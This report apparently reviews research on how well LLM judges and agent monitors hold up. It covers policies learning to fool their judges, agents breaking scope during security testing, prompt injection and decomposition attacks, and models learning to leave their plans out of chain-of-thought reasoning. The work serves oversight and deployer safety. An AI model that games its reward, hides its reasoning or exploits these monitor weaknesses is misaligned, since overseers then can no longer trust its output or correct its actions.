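approval rate = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (wrong-acceptance rate)

Training can raise the approval rate by making the policy more accurate, as the trainer intends, or by raising the wrong-acceptance rate. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems. The approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

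Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so there is little to exploit when a system is nearly always right. When the models could reason and started at 76% to 88% accuracy, the gap after training was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The problem is therefore worst on tasks the system often gets wrong, which are also the tasks where a deployer most needs a judge.

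### Where the question of size began

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how this damage changes with the judge's size. Their judges were *reward models*, language models trained to output a single score predicting which answer a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Then they optimised a policy to score well on a small model and tracked its score from the large one, which they called the gold score.

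The gold score first rose and then fell. In *best-of-n* selection, where the policy writes n answers and the judge keeps its favourite, the curve followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the policy would originally have written. α is the early gain per unit of movement, and β is how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the kind of training in the loop above, the formula is d × (α − β × log d). In both cases β fell smoothly as the judge grew, so a larger judge allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall.

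Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same judge. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, although the team had expected the larger policy to exploit the judge sooner. They tested only those two sizes and considered their models too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

The amount of training data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data made them harder to exploit, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this. A small firm that wants to train its own judge might struggle to collect even 2,000 comparisons.

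### A cheap judge and a better one

Most deployers today give a general-purpose language model a list of criteria instead of training a reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how such judges hold up in training. The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. The training judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

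The four main runs differed only in the subject and the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The two models shared the lowest input price in Norman and colleagues' study of judges, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as substantially more expensive to run, probably because it reasons at length before it answers.

A reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel played no part in training. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as

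exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

A rate of zero means that at least one panel member accepts each new credit, and a rate of one means that every member rejects all of them.

| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
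| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run, the weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. By the end, about two-thirds of what the weak judge counted as new progress did not show up in the panel's scores. With the strong judge, the two sets of scores rose together.

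The exploitation rate could rise without any loss of quality, because once a policy has learned to meet the criteria it can meet, a growing share of its new credits will be mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

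The model trained with the weak judge still finished above its starting score on HealthBench, but the decline did not show up in the judge's scores. Those scores were highest at or near the end of training, so a firm that watched only them would have kept going and ended up with a worse model than it had halfway through. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the probabilities the policy assigns to its own answers can be used to tell roughly when to stop, without a panel. A firm that rents a finished model cannot use this method because it has no access to those probabilities and no way to stop the training.

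The two judges look much closer on an ordinary accuracy test. On a separate set of medical answers graded by human experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and GPT-OSS-120B 80 on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. In training, the weaker judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge. The panel members scored 80 to 81 on the accuracy test, about the same as the strong judge, so some of the wrong credits counted in the strong judge's 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes.

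Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and results can vary a lot between runs. When Zhou repeated the self-training experiment five times with a Gemma model, the judge's approval rate became inflated in three runs. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern in both subjects and with two larger policies, which makes a chance result less likely.

### A strong judge with a bad rubric

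A stronger judge did not make the trained model better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. The three panel members preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they judged without a rubric.

The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale but did worse on most other measures, losing 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that lopsided rubrics were the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Longer answers with more claims scored well but also contained more errors. This evidence is correlational,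 and nobody has yet rerun the training with rebalanced rubrics.

The choice of judge still mattered, since overall quality fell about twice as much or more with the weak judge. But if a deployer pays for a stronger judge and keeps a poorly written rubric, the judge will apply the wrong standard more faithfully.

### The gap or the judge?

Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges differ both in quality and in how far each is ahead of the 7-billion-parameter policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks which of these differences matters. On the *gap account*, exploitation depends on the capability gap between the judge and the policy, while on the *judge account* it depends on the judge's own quality, whatever it is checking.

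The two accounts lead to different advice. If exploitability depends on the gap between the agent and the judge, a deployer with a simple agent can use a simple judge, but it has to upgrade the judge whenever it upgrades the agent. If exploitability depends on the judge's quality, even a weak agent can exploit a bad judge, and a good judge should remain hard to exploit after the agent is upgraded.

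Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, supply the mathematical model behind the gap account. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary and give each side an Elo rating, as in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind. These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues assume that this skill rises in a straight line with general ability, between a floor where a model can't play at all and a ceiling where more ability no longer helps. If the overseer's and adversary's lines are equally steep, the outcome depends only on the difference in their general ability, apart from a fixed advantage for one side, which is the gap account. If the adversary's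 line is flat, only the overseer's ability matters, which is the judge account.

Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games, and the results partly fit both accounts. Stronger overseers won more often in a debate game and a role-played escape from a laboratory, but stronger adversaries did not. Greater ability helped both sides in the social deduction game Mafia, and it helped the adversary more than the overseer in a game about hiding flaws in computer code. The researchers prompted already trained models to play and trained none against the overseer, so the results concern skill at deception and detection more than exploitability.

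The main training evidence for the gap account comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems, and the trained model started slightly below that but soon overtook it. The trained model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. With an answer checker in place of the judge, accuracy reached 77%. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the exploitation came sooner. But this change both made the judge worse and widened the gap, so either account would predict earlier exploitation.

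### Twelve pairings

Wang tried to separate the two accounts by training small policies against eight judges of several sizes and families. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of a sample of school mathematics problems before training. Wang ran each of 12 policy-judge pairings ("cells") two to four times. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and replied with a single word.

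Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers, and then left it there. The *fooled fraction* is the share of the judge's initial rejections of wrong answers that training has overturned:

fooled fraction = (wrong-acceptance rate now − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

The table shows the seven judges that Wang paired with the 0.5B policy, with the AUC of each (0.5 is chance).

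| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong-acceptance rate before | Wrong-acceptance rate, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
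| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The larger judge in each family was fooled less, though for OLMo 2 the difference is barely distinguishable from noise. Size is a much weaker predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, so a deployer that picks a judge by size could get a fairly robust one or a nearly useless one.

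A wrong-acceptance rate says little about what reaches the user until one also counts the right answers. Take the 0.5B policy and suppose that 33% of its answers are correct and that the judge always accepts 80% of those. Out of 1,000 answers, 330 are right, and the judge approves 264 of them. Before training, the Qwen2.5 7B judge also approves 16% of the 670 wrong answers, or about 107. It therefore approves 371 answers, of which 71% are right. The other figures follow in the same way:

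| Judge | Approved answers that are right, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 28% |

After training, the strong judge's approval is about as good a sign that an answer is right as the weak judge's was at the start. Answers the weak judge approves are now less likely to be right than answers overall (28% versus 33%).

The calculation makes three simplifications. First, it holds the policy's accuracy at 33%. Accuracy did stay there with the 7B judge, but it fell to 9% with the 1.5B judge, and at that level at most about one in eleven approved answers would be right. Second, it holds the acceptance rate for right answers at 80%, although a judge that accepts almost everything probably accepts more of those too. Third, it combines the 33%, which was measured on the policy's most likely answers, with wrong-acceptance rates measured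 on randomly sampled answers, which were right less often.

The policies learned little real mathematics from any of these judges. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than about four percentage points in any pairing. As a control, Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead. The 1.5B policy then gained about five points, so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress. The 0.5B policy made no clear gain even with correct rewards, but its accuracy stayed near 33%, whereas training against OLMo 2 1B lowered it to 2%.

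### What the 12 cells can't separate

Judges with lower AUC tended to be fooled more. Across the 12 cells, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the capability gap and the fooled fraction was −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Wang also compared pairings chosen in advance because the accounts predict different results for them. The Qwen2.5 3B judge is further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge is of the 1.5B policy, both in parameters and in Wang's measure of skill. On the gap account, the 3B judge should therefore have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, it reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner than the 7B judge, and 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. Another pair, with smaller judges, showed the same pattern more weakly.

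Even so, 12 cells are too few to decide between the accounts. Wang computes the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, and since there are only two policies, the gap and the AUC rank the cells similarly. The interval for the difference between the gap's and the AUC's correlations reaches zero, both for the fooled fraction and for how soon a judge was fooled. These intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the same judges and policies appear in several cells.

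The larger omission is that Wang tested only one judge smaller than the policy, although the gap account is mostly a warning about weaker judges. That judge, Qwen3 0.6B, could solve about as many problems as the policy it checked. It was fooled about as fast as a 1.5B judge, which is no sign of a gap effect. But this is weak evidence, because the smaller judge came from a different model family and both judges ended up accepting nearly everything.

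Some of the best evidence comes from studies that kept the judge fixed and changed the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run under GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, whereas the larger policies should have exploited the judge more if the gap between policy and judge drove exploitation. Gao and colleagues also found almost no difference between two policy sizes. Wang's results were mixed, with the larger policy fooling one judge later and another sooner, depending on the threshold.

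Together, these results favour the judge account for the models tested so far, but they don't rule out a threshold beyond which a much more capable policy finds mistakes that a weaker one can't. Wang cites Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes with sudden jumps. Settling this would require training several policies, some far stronger than the judges, against the same set of judges. Until then, a deployer that upgrades its agent but keeps its old judge is relying on evidence from models much weaker than those on sale.

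### Can a test in advance find the robust judges?

If quality protects a judge, a deployer would want to measure it before training starts. Wang's results are somewhat encouraging. AUC correctly predicted the order in which three held-out judges would be fooled, though a random guess would do so one time in six. AUC also leaves a lot unexplained, since Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B had nearly the same AUC with the 0.5B policy but fooled fractions of 0.67 and 0.82.

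Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where testing judges in advance did not predict how well they would work as rewards. They trained Qwen3 models of various sizes to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a score and others answered immediately, but after training both kinds agreed with the larger model to a similar degree. A policy trained with a 14B judge that did not reason kept gaining reward while its scores from the larger model fell. A policy trained with a 4B judge that did reason also scored highly with the larger model.

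The policy had earned its high marks by fooling the larger model too, so this result does not clearly favor a small judge that spends more computation per verdict. The policy, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular creative writing benchmark, where it beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A policy can therefore fool a judge that is far more capable than it is, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the gap account.

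It also means that a deployer can't always use a stronger judge to check a weaker one. Zhou showed the self-trained 4B model's wrong answers to other judges not used in its training. A 14B model from the same family accepted 57% of the wrong answers the 4B model gave before training and 77% of those it gave afterwards. Google's Gemma 3 12B went from 76% to 92%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 48% to 57%. Wang saw less of this. Answers that fooled the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 judges partly fooled it. A second judge from another family catches some of the damage, but it's hard to know how much without correct answers to compare against.

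### Deployers who train nothing

The online shop rents its agent and never trains it, but it can still optimize against its judge. The simplest way is best-of-n selection, in which the agent redrafts each reply until the judge approves. The Qwen2.5 1.5B judge from the example above would approve 57% of first drafts before any training, so nearly every customer would get an approved reply within a handful of drafts. But if all questions are equally hard, only 47% of the approved replies would be right, the same share as without redrafting. The shop's dashboard would show almost every reply approved, and the shop might conclude that its agent had improved.

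Zhou measured this effect without any further training, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote programs and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's approval exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose the best of 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. An 8-billion-parameter judge choosing from the same programs had a gap of 38 points, so the better judge was again less exploitable, but still exploitable.

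Automatic prompt tuning works in a similar way. A tool writes many versions of the agent's instructions, tries each on sample questions and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A person who rewrites the instructions every week and watches the judge's average does the same thing more slowly. Zhou and Gao and colleagues studied the selection of answers, not instructions, so we can only guess the size of the effect here, though it should grow with the number of versions. In Gao and colleagues' formula for answers, choosing the best of two moves the output by 0.19 units of KL divergence, the best of 16 by 1.8 and the best of 1,000 by 5.9. A shop that compares two prompts faces little risk, but one that lets a tool try a thousand should have a person read a sample of the replies the winning prompt produces.

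Outsiders can also exploit a judge's errors by trying repeatedly. Suppose a judge checks each reply before a shop sends it, and approves 5% of the drafts that grant an unjustified refund. A customer who is turned down can start a new chat. If each attempt is independent, the customer has a better than even chance of success after 14 attempts. If the judge approves only 1% of such drafts, it takes 69 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because the judge may repeat its verdict on a similar draft and the customer may learn from each refusal.

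The shop can change these odds without buying a better judge by capping each customer's attempts. With a cap of three, the 5% judge lets through about 14% of persistent customers, roughly the same share as the 1% judge would let through in 14 attempts. But a cap works only if the shop can recognise returning customers, and it doesn't stop a customer who finds a successful method from sharing it with others.

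## Do weaker monitors miss more when they watch AI agents at work?

Within a family of similar models, smaller monitors miss more than larger ones when both raise the same number of false alarms. Across families, size and price are poor guides to how much a monitor misses, and even a very good model misses nearly everything if the deployer doesn't show it what the agent was asked to do. Small deployers also need someone to read the alarms, and a team that can read only a few has to make its monitor less sensitive. A better model only partly solves this problem.

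### Grading an answer versus watching an agent

The shop's monitor has only the record so far, not a finished answer like the one a judge evaluates. Waiting for the outcome would settle many doubtful cases, but by then the customer would already have the money.

The evidence can also be far back in that record. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) collected 100 agent sessions of 6 to 170 tool calls, with a median of 38.5. If a customer asks for an exchange in the first message and the agent issues a refund 38 calls later, the refund looks ordinary to a monitor that reads only the last few steps.

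Harmful actions are also much rarer than wrong answers. Half the answers in JudgeBench are wrong by design. Caldwell and colleagues designed their tasks to tempt agents into breaking the rules, and 92% of the tool calls were still acceptable. In a well-run organization, 99.99% might be.

### Eight monitors and 4,897 tool calls

Caldwell and colleagues at the security company dreadnode studied agents that test clients' computer systems for weaknesses. The user's request defines which systems, accounts and actions are in bounds, and an agent that goes outside them may break the law. The agents work without a person approving each step, much as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does in auto mode. Five professional security testers labelled each of the 4,897 calls in 100 sessions and, by majority vote, judged 7.7% to be violations.

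The researchers then ran eight models as monitors. Each model judged every call five times, with more context each time:

1. a fixed set of general rules and the proposed call
2. the same, plus the user's request
3. the same, plus the agent's earlier calls
4. the same, plus summaries of what those calls returned
5. the full record, including the agent's reasoning

They rank the monitors by *F1*, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are:

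F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best monitor was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, with an F1 of 0.66 on the full record. The best proprietary monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.60 and cost almost three times as much per call. When Caldwell and colleagues scored each human tester against the majority of the other four, the average was 0.78, so the professional testers also disagreed on some judgments.

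The table shows seven of the monitors, first when given only the rules and the request, then when given the full record. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and the share of calls each monitor flagged. Costs are per 1,000 calls at June 2026 prices.

| Monitor | Recall, request only | False alarms | Cost | Recall, full record | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
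| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.2% | 12.5% | $4.20 | 84.1% | 8.1% | $17.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.7% | 19.1% | $1.84 | 64.5% | 15.4% | $3.38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5% | 13.5% | $1.15 | 63.0% | 15.2% | $3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.8% | 9.2% | $2.03 | 43.6% | 2.6% | $8.07 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 80.1% | 10.5% | $0.77 | 64.9% | 6.4% | $1.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.8% | 9.8% | $1.38 | 86.2% | 6.4% | $6.01 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B | 59.9% | 10.2% | $1.30 | 60.1% | 7.8% | $9.28 |

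When given only the request, Haiku 4.5 catches nearly as many violations as Opus 4.8, but it also flags 19% of harmless calls, against 12.5% for Opus. A firm that compared only recall would overestimate Haiku's value. If Haiku flagged fewer calls, so that its false alarm rate matched Opus's, it would also catch fewer violations. The study can't measure how many fewer because the monitors answer only yes or no.

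Across model families, a monitor's size predicts little about how well it performs. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 16 times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-35B and raises false alarms at about the same rate, but it misses twice as many violations when both receive only the request.

More context often made the weaker monitors worse. GPT-5.4-mini lost recall and raised more false alarms when it read the full record. Haiku 4.5 lost 26 points of recall, while its false alarms fell by less than four points. Sonnet 4.6's recall and false alarms both fell sharply. Only GLM-5.2 clearly improved on both measures, and most of the improvement came from seeing the agent's earlier calls alone. A long run of ordinary calls may make the next one look ordinary too, but the experiment did not test why recall fell. A small deployer with a cheap monitor should try a shorter record before paying for a longer one.

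Caldwell and colleagues recommend two setups. For most deployers, they suggest GLM-5.2 given the request and the earlier calls, which catches 87% of violations for $3.22 per 1,000 calls. Where a single miss would be unacceptable, they suggest Opus 4.8 given only the request. This setup costs 98 cents more per 1,000 calls, but it flags 188 of them instead of 133. At three minutes per flag, a person needs two and three-quarter hours to read the extra 55, and that time costs far more than the extra 98 cents.

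These figures come from one run of each setup, in one specialised field, so small differences between monitors may be noise. Two of the monitors, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, also served as agents in some sessions and may have been lenient towards their own actions.

### When the monitor can't see the request

When the monitors were given only the general rules and the proposed call, seven of the eight caught less than 5% of violations, and the eighth, GPT-5.4-mini, caught 25%. The median recall was 0.5%. Adding the user's request raised recall to between 60% and 94%, a much larger change than any difference between models in the study.

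In security testing, a call to one server can be legitimate while the same call to a neighbouring server is a violation, and only the request shows which. The shop's monitor depends less on the request. It can catch a refund larger than the original payment from the order record, because that refund is wrong whatever the customer asked for. But a refund of the right amount, to a customer who had asked only for a different size, looks fine without the chat. A ready-made filter that checks each call against a fixed list of rules also misses violations that depend on the request, however good the model inside it is.

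Leaving out the request doesn't even reliably save money. Opus 4.8 cost $6.79 per 1,000 calls without it and $4.20 with it, probably because it reasoned longer when it had less information.

### Size within one family

*ScopeJudge* can't isolate the effect of model size because it compares models from different companies, with different false alarm rates. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) come closer in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assembled about 6,200 simulated transcripts covering two kinds of misuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent obeys it as if the user had written it. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful job into requests that each look innocent.

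Each monitor rated the agent's actions for suspicion from 1 to 10 as the transcript progressed. Pramod and colleagues then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of the harmless transcripts, which makes the recall figures comparable. The last two rows of the table show *guard models*, which are small models trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

| Monitor | Recall, prompt injection | Recall, decomposition |
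|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 46.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 72.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.8% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 93.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 49.1% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The clearest evidence that weaker monitors miss more within a model family comes from prompt injection, where the smallest Qwen3.5 model misses more than half of the harmful transcripts and the largest misses two in a thousand. A model's age also matters. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, catches fewer injections than a recent model an eighth of its size.

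The differences are much smaller for decomposition attacks, perhaps partly because these unfold slowly. They take a median of ten messages to go from the agent's first harmful step to the completed harm, compared with two for injections, so a weak monitor has more chances to notice.

Guard models appeal to small teams because they are free to download and need no prompt. The ones in this study did poorly on injections because their lists of forbidden content have no category for an agent that obeys the wrong person. Newer guard models built for agents might do better.

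The wording of the question mattered more than the size of the model. The figures above for the general-purpose models come from a prompt that asked them to rate the agent's latest action. When Pramod and colleagues asked the 27B model to rate how malicious the whole conversation was, its AUC on injections fell from 0.984 to 0.607, below the 0.814 that the 2B model reached when asked about the latest action. Every transcript in that half of the benchmark contains a planted instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction itself can't tell harmless transcripts from harmful ones. A team can reword its prompt for free, but it has to know that the prompt needs rewording.

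Even the better monitors often flagged decomposition attacks too soon. Gemma 4 26B caught 94% of these transcripts, but its first flag came between the first harmful step and the completed harm in at most 43% of them. Most of the other flags came before the agent did anything harmful. An early flag can still prevent the loss, and many deployers would prefer it to a late one. But a reviewer who looks at that moment may find nothing wrong and tell the agent to continue.

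The monitors also flagged agents that behaved well. In some transcripts, the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts before the refusal, even when they were rating only the agent's actions.

All of these transcripts are synthetic. One Gemma model wrote the agents' side and simulated every tool, so real agents may be harder or easier to monitor. The comparison between monitor sizes should be more reliable than the percentages, because all the monitors read the same text.

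### Reading the agent's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a *chain of thought* before it acts, and monitors that can read this text have an advantage. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes using GPT-4o to watch a much stronger OpenAI model, from the same family as o3-mini but more capable, during its training. The stronger model had learned two shortcuts for passing programming tests without doing the work, and it often wrote down what it was about to do. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs, with similar precision.

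This made cheap monitoring look promising, since GPT-4o was a far weaker programmer than the model it watched. But the shortcuts were crude enough that a simple text search could find them afterwards, and Baker and colleagues found that a model trained to pass such a monitor's checks can learn to leave its plans out of its reasoning.

OpenAI followed this with a broader study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, which appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. It uses three kinds of evaluation, 13 in total. Some make one change to the agent's environment, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's behaviour. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways and test whether the monitor can tell which one the agent used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether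 the agent cheated.

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), larger and more capable monitors generally did better when GPT-5 Thinking was the agent, and reasoning models did better still when they thought for longer. A deployer can therefore improve a weak monitor by paying for more computation per verdict. With o4-mini as the agent, extra computation improved the monitor faster when it could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. A deployer without access to the reasoning therefore starts with a worse monitor and gets less improvement from each extra dollar spent on computation.

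*ScopeJudge* suggests that this advantage depends on the type of harm. Its fullest setup added the agent's reasoning and the complete tool results to a record that already had summaries of those results. GLM-5.2's recall stayed at 86%, Opus 4.8's fell by about a point, and Haiku 4.5's fell from 79% to 65%. The request and the call itself usually show whether a call is out of bounds. Judging whether an agent cheated on a test may require knowing what it was trying to do, which often shows only in its reasoning. The shop's refunds are probably more like out-of-bounds calls than like cheating on a test.

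### Who gets to read it

A better monitor doesn't give a deployer access to an agent's reasoning, because that access depends on the agent's provider. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, customers never receive Claude's raw chain of thought. They get a summary at most, and many models don't return one by default.

Access to a model's full reasoning used to be less restricted. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Extended thinking*, notes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models had to contact the sales team. AWS's equivalent guide, also titled *Extended thinking*, tells customers who rent Claude through Amazon's cloud service to contact their account team. A bank that spends millions with a provider is more likely to get this access than an online shop.

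A summary of the reasoning may be enough for some purposes. But according to Anthropic's earlier guide, a separate model writes the summary, so the monitor sees only what that model includes. Baker and colleagues compared full reasoning with none, and OpenAI's comparison of what monitors can see also left out summaries, so neither measures how much of the benefit of seeing the full reasoning a summary keeps.

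Large deployers usually have the advantage in monitoring, but open-weight models can reverse it, because a deployer that runs one on its own hardware can read everything the model writes. In December 2025, OpenAI compared its own models with three outside models that gave full access to their reasoning. Two of the three, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1, were open-weight. A clinic that hosts its own agent for confidentiality may therefore be able to monitor it more closely than a large firm that rents a better agent.

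The choice of agent also matters because OpenAI found that a smaller agent set to think for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller agent uses more computation and is sometimes slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI also tried asking agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This helped monitors, but much less when they could read only the agent's answer, so deployers without access to the reasoning behind it also benefit less from this method.

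### Long records

Real agent sessions can be far longer than the ones in these tests. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. The longest had over 326,000 tokens. A monitor read the record up to the objection, named the decision that most needed the user's confirmation, and cited one or two pieces of evidence.

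On average, three monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time in the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the time in the longest third. Long sessions may also be harder for other reasons, so length may not explain the whole drop.

A stronger model barely helped with this task. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's small models, cited correct evidence in 53% of all sessions, and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55%. On another task, where monitors had to explain changes in a program that contradicted its documentation but still passed its tests, Sol scored 0.60 out of 1 and Luna 0.27. This resembles the pattern for judges, where a better model helped a lot with finding the right answer but little with predicting what people would prefer.

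Sun and colleagues also tested whether monitors could tell 50 sessions that needed the user's attention from 50 that didn't. Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that needed attention and 88% of those that didn't, so its high recall came from flagging nearly everything. Kimi K3 flagged 50% and 40%, respectively, and GLM-5.3 flagged 46% and 36%. With so few sessions, these ten-point gaps could be chance. When a program first sorted the record by task, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, which suggests that part of its difficulty was navigating the record.

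These decisions were debatable rather than harmful, and a payment to the wrong person should be easier for a monitor to spot. But a deployer whose rules depend on judgment, such as "don't make big changes without asking", should expect results closer to these.

### Ten harmful calls in 100,000

Suppose only 10 of the shop's 100,000 monthly tool calls are harmful, instead of the 1,000 in the first section's example. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.4% then raises about 400 false alarms a month, and one with a rate of 4% raises about 4,000. If a person needs three minutes to check each one, the first monitor's false alarms take 20 hours a month and the second's take 200, which is more than one full-time job. If both monitors catch eight of the ten harmful calls, about one alarm in 50 is real with the first monitor and one in 500 with the second.

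Review time can cost more than the monitor itself. As a purely hypothetical example, if Claude Haiku 5.5 had the 4% rate and Claude Opus 5.5 the 0.4% rate, Opus would save 180 hours of review a month. Opus costs $3,510 a month more on the earlier price table, so it would be cheaper overall for any deployer whose reviewers cost more than $19.50 an hour.

Both rates are low compared with those in the benchmarks. GLM-5.2, in the setup that Caldwell and colleagues recommend for most deployers, flagged about 7% of harmless calls. At that rate, the shop would have about 7,200 alarms and 360 hours of review a month. Ordinary shop traffic should set off fewer alarms than tasks designed to tempt the agent, but that doesn't justify assuming a rate of 0.4% without measuring it.

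Pramod and colleagues' 10% limit applies to whole transcripts rather than single calls. If the shop's calls came in 5,000 sessions of 20 calls each, 10% would be about 500 alarms, though a session takes longer to read than a single call.

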